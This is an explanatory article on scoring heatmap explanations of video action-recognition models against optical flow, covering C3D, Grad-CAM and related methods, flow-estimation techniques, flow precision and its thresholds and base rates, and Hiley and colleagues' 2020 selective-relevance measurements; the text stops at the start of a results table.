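# Optical flow as a reference for judging whether explanations of video models highlight motion

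## Video models, heatmap explanations and optical flow

An action-recognition model is a neural network that takes a short video clip and outputs a label for what someone in it is doing, such as "javelin throw" or "juggling". A heatmap explanation scores each pixel in every frame by how much it contributed to the output. Optical flow is calculated separately, from the video alone, and estimates how far and in which direction the content of each pixel moves between one frame and the next. A heatmap alone doesn't show whether the highlighted areas are moving, so some researchers overlay it on the optical flow and measure how much of the highlighted area moves. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) scored several kinds of heatmap this way in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, treating optical flow as the correct answer about motion.

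### From a stack of frames to a label

Early video models ran an image classifier on each frame separately and then pooled the results. These models can use only what single frames contain, such as a racquet or a surfboard. If the pooling is a plain average, shuffling the frames doesn't change the output.

A 3D convolutional network takes in a stack of frames as one block with dimensions of height, width and time. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) built a well-known example, C3D, in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. C3D is old and small by present standards, but Hiley and colleagues used it for their scores. Its input is 16 frames, about half a second of video, each 112 pixels high and wide. That makes 200,704 voxels, where a voxel is one pixel position in one frame.

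The basic operation is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides over the input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. In an image network the kernel might cover 3×3 pixels. In C3D it covers 3×3 pixels in three successive frames, so each sum combines space and time. A kernel with negative weights for the first frame and matching positive weights for the third gives zero where nothing changes and a large value where something has just arrived. But a kernel can also have identical weights for all three frames, in which case it responds to edges that stand still. Training determines which kinds of kernel a network ends up with, so the network can use motion but doesn't have to. A later section discusses how much trained networks rely on still objects and scenery instead.

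Tran and colleagues tested whether convolving over time as well as space improves action recognition. They trained otherwise similar networks, with kernels spanning one, three, five or seven frames, on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos showing 101 human actions. The one-frame version, which applies ordinary image convolution to each frame separately, did clearly worst, and the three-frame version did best. The researchers attributed the gap to the one-frame version's inability to model motion. This is a reasonable interpretation, though accuracy alone cannot confirm it.

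Between the convolutions, pooling layers shrink the block by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. By the last convolutional layer, C3D has reduced 16 frames of 112×112 pixels to a grid of 2×7×7 cells. Two more layers of 4,096 units each combine information from the whole grid. An output layer then turns the result into one score per action, and the action with the highest score becomes the label.

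### Four ways to make a heatmap

Researchers devised the four methods below for image classifiers. All four apply to video with little change, because they work backwards from the output score and do not depend on the number of input dimensions. A position's relevance is the number that a heatmap assigns to it.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, starts at the last convolutional layer. The output there is a set of feature maps A_k, each recording where in the input one learned pattern occurred. For a chosen class, the method calculates how much the class score would change with a small change in each cell of a map, and averages those gradients over the map to get a weight α_k. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

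heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

The heatmap is as coarse as the layer it comes from, so it has to be stretched to the size of the input. In C3D, 98 values are spread over 200,704 voxels. Each value covers eight frames, so the heatmap can barely show motion within them.

Guided backpropagation gives much finer detail. It follows the gradient of the score back to the input pixels, with one change. Networks of this type contain many units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. At each of these units, the method sets the returning signal to zero if the unit's input was negative on the forward pass or if the returning gradient is negative. This keeps the evidence that raises the score. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), note that the result is no longer a true gradient. The method also has trouble telling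 classes apart. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly the same picture whether they asked about the cat or the dog.

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to the coarse Grad-CAM map by enlarging it to the input's size and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The detail remains only where the Grad-CAM map has high values.

Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), divides the output score among the pixels instead of measuring how sensitive the score is to each one. It treats the whole score as relevance at the top of the network, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, layer by layer down to the pixels. In the middle layers, the shares are proportional to each input's positive contribution. If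 a unit has 6 points of relevance, and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. Under the method's assumptions, each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

### The racquet and the swing

Suppose a network labels a clip "tennis swing", and the heatmap is bright over the racquet and forearm in the middle frames. The network could be recognizing the racquet from a single frame, because racquets occur in hardly any other class of its training videos. Its kernels could also be responding to a long object sweeping through an arc. Relevance would fall on the same voxels in both cases, since the racquet is the thing that swings. A heatmap has one number per voxel, and separating the two cases would take at least two, one for appearance and one for change. Freezing the clip on one frame and running the network again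 would separate them, but the original heatmap is not enough.

Hiley, Preece and Hicks's survey *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (2019) points out that viewers of a heatmap played as a video cannot easily tell whether an area matters for its spatial or its temporal content. An example comes from *Saliency Tubes* (2019), which extended an earlier relative of Grad-CAM to video and applied it to a network that had learned only verbs, such as "open", from kitchen footage. As a door swung open, the heat gathered on it, and after the door had left the picture, the heat stayed where the door had been. The paper takes this as a sign that the network registers the door's movement. That may be right, but the heatmap again came from a coarse final grid stretched over 16 frames, and the stretching could also have left heat in an empty place.

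### How software estimates optical flow

To check a heatmap against movement, one needs some record of where the movement was. Optical flow supplies it as a field of arrows, one per pixel. The usual starting point is brightness constancy, the assumption that a point on an object keeps its brightness as it moves. Write I(x, y, t) for the brightness at column x, row y and time t. If the point at (x, y) moves u pixels across and v pixels down by the next frame, then

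I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t)

For a small shift, brightness changes roughly in a straight line around the pixel, and the left side is close to I(x, y, t) + I_x u + I_y v + I_t. Here I_x and I_y are the slopes of brightness across and down the image, and I_t is the change at that fixed pixel from one frame to the next. Subtracting I(x, y, t) from both sides leaves the brightness-constancy equation:

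I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0

The slopes and the change are measured from the video, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, u and v. Suppose brightness rises by 10 units per pixel from left to right, does not vary from top to bottom, and the pixel turns 20 units darker. Then 10u − 20 = 0, so the content moved two pixels to the right. But v is multiplied by zero, so the pattern could also have moved up or down by any amount. This is called the aperture problem because, when you view a straight edge through a small hole, you can see only the part of its movement that is at right angles to the edge. On a blank wall, both slopes are zero, so the equation gives no information about u or v.

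Every method therefore assumes something about how the arrows of different pixels relate, nearly always some version of "neighbours move alike". In the classical approach of Horn and Schunck, as summarised in *RAFT* (Teed and Deng, 2020), the software looks for the flow field that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for violations of brightness constancy and one for differences between neighbouring arrows. Both penalties are squared, so one large difference adds more than several small ones. If an arm moves 10 pixels in front of a still wall, one abrupt jump in the flow adds 10² = 100, while ten steps of one pixel each add only 10 × 1² = 10. The solution with the lowest total penalty therefore spreads the arm's movement over the wall.

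TV-L1 penalises absolute values instead of squares. A single jump in the flow then gets the same penalty as a staircase of smaller steps that add up to the same change, so the flow can end sharply at the edge of the arm. TV stands for total variation, the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and L1 for the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values used to penalise errors in brightness.

Gunnar Farnebäck's 2003 method fits a curved surface, a quadratic polynomial, to the brightness around each pixel in both frames and calculates how far that surface has moved. In one dimension, moving the curve ax² + bx + c to the right by d pixels leaves a unchanged and changes b to b − 2ad, so comparing the two values of b gives d. In two dimensions, this comparison still can't determine motion along a straight edge, so the method combines the equations from a window of pixels, assuming that they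 share a displacement or that it varies across the window in some simple way.

Formulas based on local slopes hold only for small shifts. The standard workaround is to estimate large movements on a shrunken copy of the frames and then refine them at full size. Teed and Deng point out that this can miss small objects that move fast. Their own estimator, RAFT, learns what the older methods assumed. One network turns each frame into a grid of features, with a list of 256 numbers for every block of 8×8 pixels. The software compares every position in the first frame's grid with every position in the second's and stores all the similarities. A second network starts from a flow of zero everywhere, looks up the similarities around the place where each arrow currently points, and repeatedly corrects the arrow. It learns which corrections to make by training on frames whose true flow is known. The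 assumption about neighbours is still present, but it is now encoded in the network's weights and reflects the training footage.

The standard measure of accuracy is end-point error, the distance in pixels between the tip of the estimated arrow and the tip of the true one:

end-point error = √((u_est − u_true)² + (v_est − v_true)²)

If the content moved 3 pixels across and 4 down and the estimate is no movement, the error is 5 pixels. Benchmarks usually report the average error over all pixels. KITTI, a benchmark of driving scenes, instead counts bad pixels, which *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026) describes as those whose error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true movement. The best-known source of true motion is Sintel, which *FlyingDrones* (2026) describes as 1,064 frames from an open-source animated film. The film was rendered by computer, so the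 true movement of each pixel is available. Sintel comes in a clean version and a harder final version with motion blur, haze and defocus.

On the final version, RAFT reduced the average error to 2.855 pixels, from the previous best published result of 4.098. Its successors have roughly halved that error, and they supply the missing assumption with fewer and fewer built-in components. WAFT (2025) dropped the stored table of similarities but kept the repeated corrections. *FlowIt* (2026) matches positions across the whole of both frames using transformers (networks that let every position exchange information with others) and optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. *FreeFlow* (Bargatin, Yakovenko and colleagues, 2026) removed the flow-specific parts altogether. Its transformer predicts the arrows in a single pass, with an average error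 on Sintel of 0.68 pixels for the clean version and 1.48 for the final one.

Bargatin and colleagues tuned a separate copy of their model for each benchmark. *FAST* (2026) reports an average error of 0.94 pixels on clean Sintel, using the same weights for every benchmark. Computing flow for web videos is closer to the second case, because those videos have no true flow to tune on. These averages also don't measure how often an estimator marks a still pixel as moving, the mistake that matters most when flow is used to check a heatmap.

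### Faithful and plausible explanations

Plausibility is how well a heatmap matches what a person expects the model to use. For example, a heatmap that highlights a tennis player's arm looks right to almost anyone. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches what the model did use, and a heatmap can have either property without the other.

Selvaraju and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was useful because it was implausible. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Grad-CAM maps showed the network responding to faces and hairstyles rather than the stethoscopes and uniforms one might have hoped for. In the pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A method that always highlighted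 the stethoscope would have seemed more plausible to viewers but hidden the bias. Hiley and colleagues likewise warn in their 2019 survey that an explanation can highlight the salient object perfectly and still misrepresent the model.

Plausibility is easy to score, because people can draw a box around the actor or mark where they looked. Faithfulness is harder to score, because no annotator can mark which voxels a network used. Those voxels depend on how millions of weights combine for a particular input, and the heatmap is itself an attempt to identify them, so more careful filming or more annotators would not help.

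Formal requirements are not enough to identify a correct heatmap either. Montavon and colleagues ask that relevances be non-negative and add up to the model's score, then show that two absurd heatmaps meet both requirements. One spreads the score evenly over the image, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

That leaves indirect testing. One can cover part of the input, measure how far the score falls, and check whether the heatmap was bright there. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with 2,510 images and found rank correlations of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These are all weak, since 1 would mean identical orderings. Covering part of the input is also an imperfect reference, because it produces images unlike any the model trained on, and some of the fall in the score may come from that difference.

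*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) compared six explanation methods for video on several such measures, and the best method depended on the measure. In the pointing game, which checks whether the hottest spot of a heatmap falls on the right object, accuracy was at most 53%. A miss can occur because the heatmap is poor or because it accurately shows that the model used something else, and the score is the same in both cases.

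Hiley and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper that they could not measure the correctness of heatmaps directly because they had no ground truth. They used optical flow as the reference for a narrower measure, the share of highlighted voxels that also have flow. Flow can be computed for any clip, without annotators or access to the network. But it records where the clip moves regardless of how the network uses that motion, so the swinging racquet counts as motion for both of the imagined tennis networks.

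## How flow precision is calculated and what it can register

Flow precision is the share of a heatmap's highlighted voxels that lie where optical flow shows movement. Hiley and colleagues used it to check heatmaps that they had filtered to show only motion. The result depends heavily on the threshold the researcher sets for counting a voxel as moving, and on how much of the clip is moving.

### The argument for flow as a reference

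Optical flow marks where things move, so relevance attributed to motion in a heatmap should lie on voxels with flow. Hiley and colleagues make nearly the same argument, and count relevance on voxels with little flow as incorrectly assigned.

The argument applies to heatmaps that are meant to show motion. An ordinary Grad-CAM map covers both appearance and motion, so relevance on a still voxel may be correct. For such a map, low flow precision describes where the relevance fell and does not measure error.

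Even for a motion heatmap, lying on moving voxels is necessary but not sufficient, as the racquet example shows. A heatmap that simply marked the moving voxels, without using the network at all, would score 100% for every network, trained or not. A high score therefore can't confirm a motion heatmap, though a low score can count against it.

The necessary condition can also fail, because relevance that comes from motion can fall on a still area. For example, a network can detect that a ball has moved away by seeing the patch of wall it uncovers. That patch has no flow in the later frame, yet its relevance comes from motion. Widening the moving area by a few voxels would include such cases, but it would also count some still wall as moving.

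References of this kind are safest when the rest of the picture carries no information. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that comparing heatmaps with object outlines assumes the model bases its decision on the object and not its surroundings, which can't be guaranteed with real photographs. The paper therefore uses computer-rendered shapes on a plain grey surface and asks a model questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is. The model correctly answers 98.2% of the 39,761 questions in the simpler set, each of which is about a single object. Relevance on the grey surface is hard to justify in this setting. In a tennis video, however, a model can reasonably use the court to identify the sport, even though the court doesn't move.

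*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) raises a similar objection to scoring video heatmaps against hand-drawn boxes. The objection also applies to optical flow.

### The formula and its thresholds

Write R for the relevance at each voxel and O for the flow. Let I_R be 1 where relevance is positive and 0 elsewhere, and let I_O be 1 where flow is positive and 0 elsewhere. Then

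P = Σ(I_R × I_O) / Σ I_R

Both sums run over every row, column and frame. The denominator counts the highlighted voxels, and the numerator counts those that are also moving.

Relevance is clearly positive or not only once each voxel has a single value. Guided backpropagation gives three, one each for red, green and blue, which must be combined. *CLEVR-XAI* compares ten ways to combine them, and the best one depends on the score. The choice also affects flow precision. If the three values are added, they can cancel, which removes the voxel from the highlighted set. Adding their squares makes every voxel with any signal positive, so the heatmap may highlight nearly the whole clip. Hiley and colleagues centred their heatmaps on zero so that voxels of negligible relevance would drop out.

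For flow, "positive" is not defined until someone defines it. Flow at a voxel is an arrow with a horizontal part u and a vertical part v, and an object moving left has a negative u. The natural substitute is the arrow's length, or magnitude:

|O| = √(u² + v²)

Estimators rarely return a magnitude of exactly zero. Camera noise and compression add small changes in brightness, and the assumption that neighbours move alike spreads some estimated movement into still areas. If any magnitude above zero counted, almost every voxel would count as moving, so the flow mask includes only voxels whose flow exceeds a threshold.

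Hiley and colleagues refer only to positive flow and specify neither an estimator nor a threshold, whereas Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) specify both in *Inertial Video World Models*. They compare predicted robot videos with real recordings and treat a pixel as moving if RAFT estimates a shift of at least one pixel. They also warn that a discrepancy between two RAFT estimates is not an error relative to measured motion.

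A frame of 10 by 10 pixels can show how much the threshold matters. Suppose the estimator returns a shift of 3 pixels for the 20 pixels of a moving arm, 0.3 for the 30 pixels around the arm, and 0.02 for the other 50. A heatmap highlights 30 pixels, with 15 on the arm, 9 around it and 6 elsewhere.

| Flow must exceed | Pixels in flow mask | Highlighted pixels in mask | Flow precision | Share of frame in mask | Ratio |
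|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 100 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 pixels | 50 | 24 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 pixel | 20 | 15 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 5 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The same heatmap on the same frame scores anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove pixels from the mask, so precision never increases. The ratio in the last column can increase even when precision falls. Here, raising the threshold lowers precision from 80% to 50% but makes the heatmap look better compared with chance.

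The motion that a pixel threshold registers also depends on the size of the frames and the time between them. A shift of 2 pixels in a frame 320 pixels wide becomes 0.7 pixels when the frame is shrunk to C3D's 112, which is below a threshold of one. Skipping every second frame roughly doubles the shift of anything in steady motion. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) takes one flow magnitude per frame and divides it by the largest in the clip, so that the values run from 0 to 1 at any resolution. But in a clip where nothing moves, the largest value is noise, and the division raises it to 1.

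### Base rate and chance

The base rate is the share of all voxels that lie inside the flow mask, and it equals the flow precision expected from highlighting voxels at random. With a threshold of one pixel, the example has a precision of 50% and a base rate of 20%, so the heatmap highlights moving pixels 2.5 times as often as random highlighting would.

This ratio has a ceiling that changes from clip to clip. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate. That allows a ratio of 5 in the example, but only 1.25 in a clip where 80% of voxels move. A chance-corrected score avoids the moving ceiling. With b for the base rate, it is

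(P − b) / (1 − b)

A heatmap at chance level gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The example gets (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375.

Precision has to be corrected for each clip's base rate before it is averaged over clips. Suppose one clip has a base rate of 10% and a precision of 20%, and another has a base rate of 80% and a precision of 70%. The heatmap did twice as well as chance on the first clip and worse than chance on the second, but its overall performance looks like chance because the average precision and the average base rate are both 45%.

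How far a score must exceed the base rate before luck is an unlikely explanation depends on whether the highlighted pixels are scattered or clustered. If you scattered 30 highlighted pixels at random over the example frame, about 6 would land on the arm, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so getting 15 by luck would be very rare. But relevance and movement both tend to come in patches. A compact patch of 30 pixels placed at random may cover much of the arm or miss it altogether, so 15 hits would be much less surprising. A fairer control keeps the shape of the heatmap, for instance by sliding it to random positions or using the heatmap of another clip.

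Chance levels can be high enough to mislead. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for VideoMamba, a network that reads a clip as one long sequence. One test used COIN, a collection of instructional videos with the start and end of each step marked, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on frames inside the step. The researchers point out that relevance spread evenly over the clip would score the same as the share of frames inside the step, which is a base rate in time instead of space. Their random control scored 0.50, and so did Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Their own method, also called READ, scored about 0.60. Without the random control, a reader might take 0.50 to mean that Integrated Gradients was half right.

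A control can also beat chance without access to the network. Trędowicz and colleagues took 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes drawn around the hands and objects, and made a fixed map that is brightest in the middle of every frame. Its peak fell inside a box in 70% of frames, compared with 66% for Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, on the mid-sized version of VideoMamba. People tend to point cameras at the action, so movement is probably concentrated near the centre too. A centre map would therefore be a useful control for flow precision.

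### Scores that weigh relevance or measure coverage

Flow precision treats a barely highlighted voxel like the brightest one in the clip. Keep the one-pixel threshold, and suppose that the 15 highlighted pixels on the arm have a relevance of 0.2 each, while the 15 still ones have 0.8 each. Relevance-weighted precision divides the relevance inside the flow mask by all the positive relevance:

P_w = (15 × 0.2) / (15 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.8) = 3 / 15 = 20%

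Half the highlighted pixels are moving, which equals the base rate, so the relevance is no more concentrated on movement than if it had been spread evenly over the frame.

A heatmap that highlights only one moving pixel fails in the opposite way. Its flow precision and weighted precision are both 100%. The table compares both heatmaps on a wider range of scores. The correlation is calculated as if the arm moved at a single speed and everything else were still.

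| Score | Definition | 30-pixel heatmap | One moving pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow precision | highlighted voxels in mask ÷ all highlighted voxels | 50% | 100% |
| Relevance-weighted precision | relevance in mask ÷ all relevance | 20% | 100% |
| Top-K share | share of the K most relevant voxels that lie in the mask, where K is the size of the mask | 25% | depends on ties |
| Recall | highlighted voxels in mask ÷ all voxels in mask | 75% | 5% |
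| Intersection over union | highlighted voxels in mask ÷ voxels that are highlighted, in the mask or both | 43% | 5% |
| Pointing game | whether the most relevant voxel lies in the mask | miss | hit |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of relevance with flow magnitude | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Relevance-weighted precision is called relevance mass accuracy in *CLEVR-XAI*, energy pointing by Trędowicz and colleagues, and the energy game in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), which also lists an overlap score that considers only which pixels are positive. The advantage of relevance-weighted precision is that it needs no threshold for how much relevance makes a voxel highlighted. As *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) notes, it is undefined when a heatmap has no positive relevance, because the denominator is then zero.

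Flow precision is also sensitive to extreme values. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), whose title refers to information flow, not optical flow, considered a weighted score for image heatmaps and rejected it. Under that score, plain gradients ranked best on one network because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. The paper uses the top-K share instead. For an object whose box contains n pixels, this is the fraction of the n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the box.

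The top-K share fixes the highlighted area at the size of the mask, so precision and recall are equal and a heatmap gains nothing by highlighting only a tiny area. It ignores how much more relevant one voxel is than the next. Like any overlap score, it also has a base rate, so nearly every heatmap scores well when the mask covers most of the picture. *Restricting the Flow* limited this effect by testing only the 11,849 images whose boxes covered less than 33% of the area. A similar limit on the flow mask would exclude clips where almost everything moves.

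A one-pixel heatmap would have low recall. Hiley and colleagues did not calculate recall because camera movement produces flow unrelated to the activity, a problem discussed in a later section. Recall can also penalise a faithful heatmap. If a network recognises a tennis swing from the racquet and forearm alone, a faithful heatmap should leave the player's moving legs dark, and its recall will be low. *CLEVR-XAI* makes the same objection to intersection over union, which favours heatmaps that cover the whole object even though a classifier may use only part of it.

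Intersection over union falls both when a heatmap extends outside the mask and when it misses part of it, so you can't tell from the score alone which happened. Calculating it also requires a rule for what counts as highlighted. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 25% of positions in every heatmap, which makes methods comparable but sets another upper limit on the score. If only 5% of a clip moves, a heatmap that highlights 25% of it cannot score above 20%.

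The pointing game, which checks only the hottest point of a heatmap, comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It treats coarse and fine heatmaps fairly equally, because a heatmap doesn't have to cover the whole object. The paper also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, on images at least 224 pixels across. In a 112×112 frame, that margin would turn one moving pixel into a 31×31 square, or 7.7% of the frame. The baseline is again high, since always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on one set of photographs. A method that passes relevance backwards layer by layer scored 68.1% there on one of the networks.

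These scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders, so reporting only one of them can determine which method looks better. On the clips with boxes around hands and objects, Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with MambaLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network. MambaLRP's peak fell inside a box in 90% of frames, compared with 81% for READ, but READ placed more of its positive relevance inside the boxes, 86% compared with 81% for MambaLRP.

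### Correlation and direction

Correlation removes the need for either threshold. Pearson's coefficient divides the covariance of two lists of numbers, here relevance and flow magnitude, by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. If the flow list contains only zeros and ones, as a flow mask does, the covariance has a simple form:

cov(R, I_O) = mean(R) × (P_w − b)

So the correlation with a flow mask already accounts for chance. It is zero exactly when relevance-weighted precision equals the base rate, which is why the 30-pixel heatmap gets 0.00 in the table.

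When the flow keeps its real magnitudes, the score also depends on speed. The head of a racquet moves much faster than the player's shoulders, so a heatmap that favours the racquet will correlate better with flow. But the argument for flow doesn't imply that a network should rely more on faster motion, and a slow turn of the shoulders could be what distinguishes two strokes.

Unlike Pearson correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract each list's average, so the two measures can give opposite results. Suppose four frames have flow magnitudes of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and relevances of 0.9, 1, 1 and 0.9. The cosine similarity is 0.93, but the Pearson correlation is −1 because relevance is lowest in the frames where flow is highest. Two lists without negative numbers can never have a negative cosine similarity, and they often have a high one. Vasu and colleagues calculate both measures on lists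 with one value per frame. These lists also don't record where in the frame relevance or motion occurs, so relevance on a still wall would count as agreement if an arm were moving elsewhere in the frame.

Agreement in direction requires an explanation that consists of arrows. A heatmap has no direction to compare, but researchers can extract arrows from the internal workings of some video generators. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) defines directional alignment by shrinking or stretching every arrow to length 1, multiplying it with the matching flow arrow, and averaging:

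DA = mean( f_ref / ‖f_ref‖ · f_gen / ‖f_gen‖ )

Here f_ref is the reference flow and f_gen is the arrow from the generator. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Length has no effect, so an arrow pointing 30 pixels across and 40 down scores 1 against a true movement of 3 across and 4 down. The paper therefore adds a Pearson correlation over all the horizontal and vertical components, which responds to the arrows' relative lengths but would not change if every arrow were ten times too long.

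The direction of the estimated flow is mostly noise where almost nothing moves, so Gao and colleagues score direction only on pixels that pass their one-pixel threshold. *ACWM-RM* (2026), which compares generated robot videos with real ones, similarly uses flow to find boxes around moving regions, because the still background dilutes any average over the whole frame. Restricting flow precision to moving regions would make it useless, because that would discard the relevance on still voxels that the score is meant to detect.

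Neither matching optical flow's direction nor overlapping with its location proves that a model uses motion. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) uses average cosine similarity with optical flow to identify parts of a robot-control model that follow movement. The paper notes that this score does not establish whether the robot's task depends on those parts, and tests that separately.

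### What a reader needs beside the score

To interpret a flow precision of 50%, a reader needs to know the estimator, the threshold, the frame size and the interval between frames, which together determine the flow mask. The report should also give the base rate for each clip, the share of voxels that the heatmap highlights and the rule for highlighting them. The last two would show whether the score is based on only a handful of pixels.

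The baselines should highlight the same number of voxels as the heatmap. Besides scattered and shifted random maps, an edge detector is a particularly useful baseline. It marks abrupt changes of brightness within a single frame and uses neither the network nor any other frame. Its map may still have a flow precision well above the base rate, because many of the things that move in a clip are people and equipment, which have many edges, and because flow estimators detect movement most easily where brightness varies. Fine-grained methods such as guided backpropagation produce maps that look much like edge maps, so their flow precision needs this comparison most.

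Another control is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and calculate the heatmap again. Trędowicz and colleagues did this and found almost no correlation between the new maps and the originals, at most 0.06 on the mid-sized network. But two uncorrelated maps can still have the same flow precision if they highlight different parts of the same moving person, so the control also requires recalculating the precision for the random network.

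A usable entry might state that flow was computed with RAFT on successive 112×112 frames, with a threshold of one pixel and a base rate of 20%. It might then report that the heatmap highlights 30% of voxels and has a flow precision of 50%, compared with 45% for an edge map of equal area. The heatmap would score 30 percentage points above chance but only 5 above the edge map, which uses no information about the network or the movement.

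## The 2020 measurements on UCF-101

Hiley and colleagues introduced flow precision to evaluate a filter called selective relevance, which keeps the parts of a heatmap that change quickly from frame to frame. On UCF-101 clips, the filter raised the flow precision of deep Taylor decomposition from 27.79% to 41.09%, with smaller gains for Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation scored highest, but the researchers doubt its result.

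### Subtracting frozen frames

Selective relevance followed an earlier attempt to isolate motion. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, took a single frame, repeated it until it filled C3D's whole input, and calculated a heatmap for the same class as before. Nothing moves in such a clip, so the relevance has to come from the frame's appearance. They did this for every frame and subtracted the results from the original heatmap:

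temporal relevance = relevance in the real clip − relevance in the frozen clip

They repeated the frame instead of filling the remaining input with black, because a sudden change to black would itself look like an event in time.

One of the two examples shows a man doing pull-ups. The original heatmap marks most of the scene as relevant, especially edges, and the frozen-frame heatmap marks edges even more heavily. After the subtraction, positive relevance remains on the man's head and the core of his body, while the background, the metal frame and the video's watermark turn negative. The remaining positive relevance is concentrated at the top and bottom of the exercise, when the movement reverses. In the other example, a tennis serve, the remaining relevance falls on the ball and the player's upper body.

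Freezing the clip also showed that C3D's prediction depended on more than a single frame. For four frozen frames of the pull-up clip, the network predicted "wall push-ups" once, "golf swing" once and "clean and jerk" twice. Hiley and colleagues observed similar changes with other test clips.

The subtraction itself is harder to justify. Deep Taylor decomposition divides the network's score among the voxels, and the real and frozen clips have different scores. Suppose the score for pull-ups is 12 in the real clip and 15 in a frozen one. If each heatmap adds up to its score, the temporal relevance adds up to −3. The motion would then seem to count against pull-ups, even if the network chose that label only when the man was moving. Hiley and colleagues saw a similar result, with more relevance for pull-ups in frozen clips that the network had labelled "clean and jerk" than in the same frames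 of the correctly labelled clip. They concluded that their method was only an approximation.

An exact split between appearance and change may not exist, because a C3D kernel combines them in one sum and the next layer combines those sums again. Freezing the clip alters both kinds of input, because the network then receives the same appearance in every frame. The method also needs an extra run of the network for each frame, or 16 for a C3D clip.

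### Selective relevance

The 2020 method works on the finished heatmap and needs no extra runs. Its first step is to measure how fast relevance changes at each voxel, using a Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. Applied over time, the filter subtracts the value in the previous frame from the value in the next one, usually with some averaging over neighbouring pixels. Without the averaging, the slope is

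S(x, y, t) = R(x, y, t + 1) − R(x, y, t − 1)

The second step sets a threshold at a multiple of the standard deviation of these slopes. Voxels with slopes steeper than the threshold form a mask. Multiplying the original heatmap by this mask leaves the relevance that the method attributes to motion, and the remaining relevance counts as spatial.

Suppose a voxel's relevance is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three successive frames. Its slope in the middle frame is 0.7. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15, a threshold of four standard deviations is 0.6. The voxel's slope exceeds this, so it keeps its relevance of 0.5. A voxel with a constant relevance of 0.9 has a slope of zero and is removed, although it mattered more to the network's decision.

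Hiley and colleagues mention thresholds of both four and two standard deviations. In any set of numbers, at most 1/k² of the values can lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of two can keep up to 25% of C3D's 200,704 voxels and a threshold of four up to 6.25%. If the slopes followed a bell curve, a threshold of two would keep about 4.6% (roughly 9,000 voxels) and a threshold of four about 0.006% (roughly 13 voxels). Heatmap slopes probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true numbers should lie between these estimates and the upper limits. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which threshold produced which results.

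The threshold also affects what Hiley and colleagues call selectivity for motion. The filter can keep at most 6.25% of the voxels, so it will discard most of any heatmap that covers much of the clip, whatever the network relied on. The amount discarded is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a decision came from still appearance, although they argue that their method reveals and quantifies the network's spatial bias, its reliance on what single frames show. The amount can still be used to compare heatmaps under the same threshold.

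A more basic problem is that changing relevance does not necessarily mean the network is responding to motion. If a network recognises a racquet by its shape, the relevance follows the racquet across the picture, rising at the voxels it enters and falling at those it leaves, so the filter counts it as motion. Conversely, if a juggler's hands stay within a small area for the whole clip, a network that responds to their continual movement could give that area steady relevance, which the filter would remove as spatial. Selective relevance only tests how the heatmap behaves, whereas the 2019 method, though crude, tested how the network behaved without motion.

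### The precision scores

For the measurements, Hiley and colleagues used a C3D network with 74% accuracy and 1,010 UCF-101 videos, an average of ten for each of the 101 actions. They divided the videos into 12,219 clips and compared the highlighted voxels with optical flow. Three of the methods improved as follows:

| Method | Flow precision before filtering | After filtering | Gain in points | After ÷ before |
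|---|---|---|---|---|
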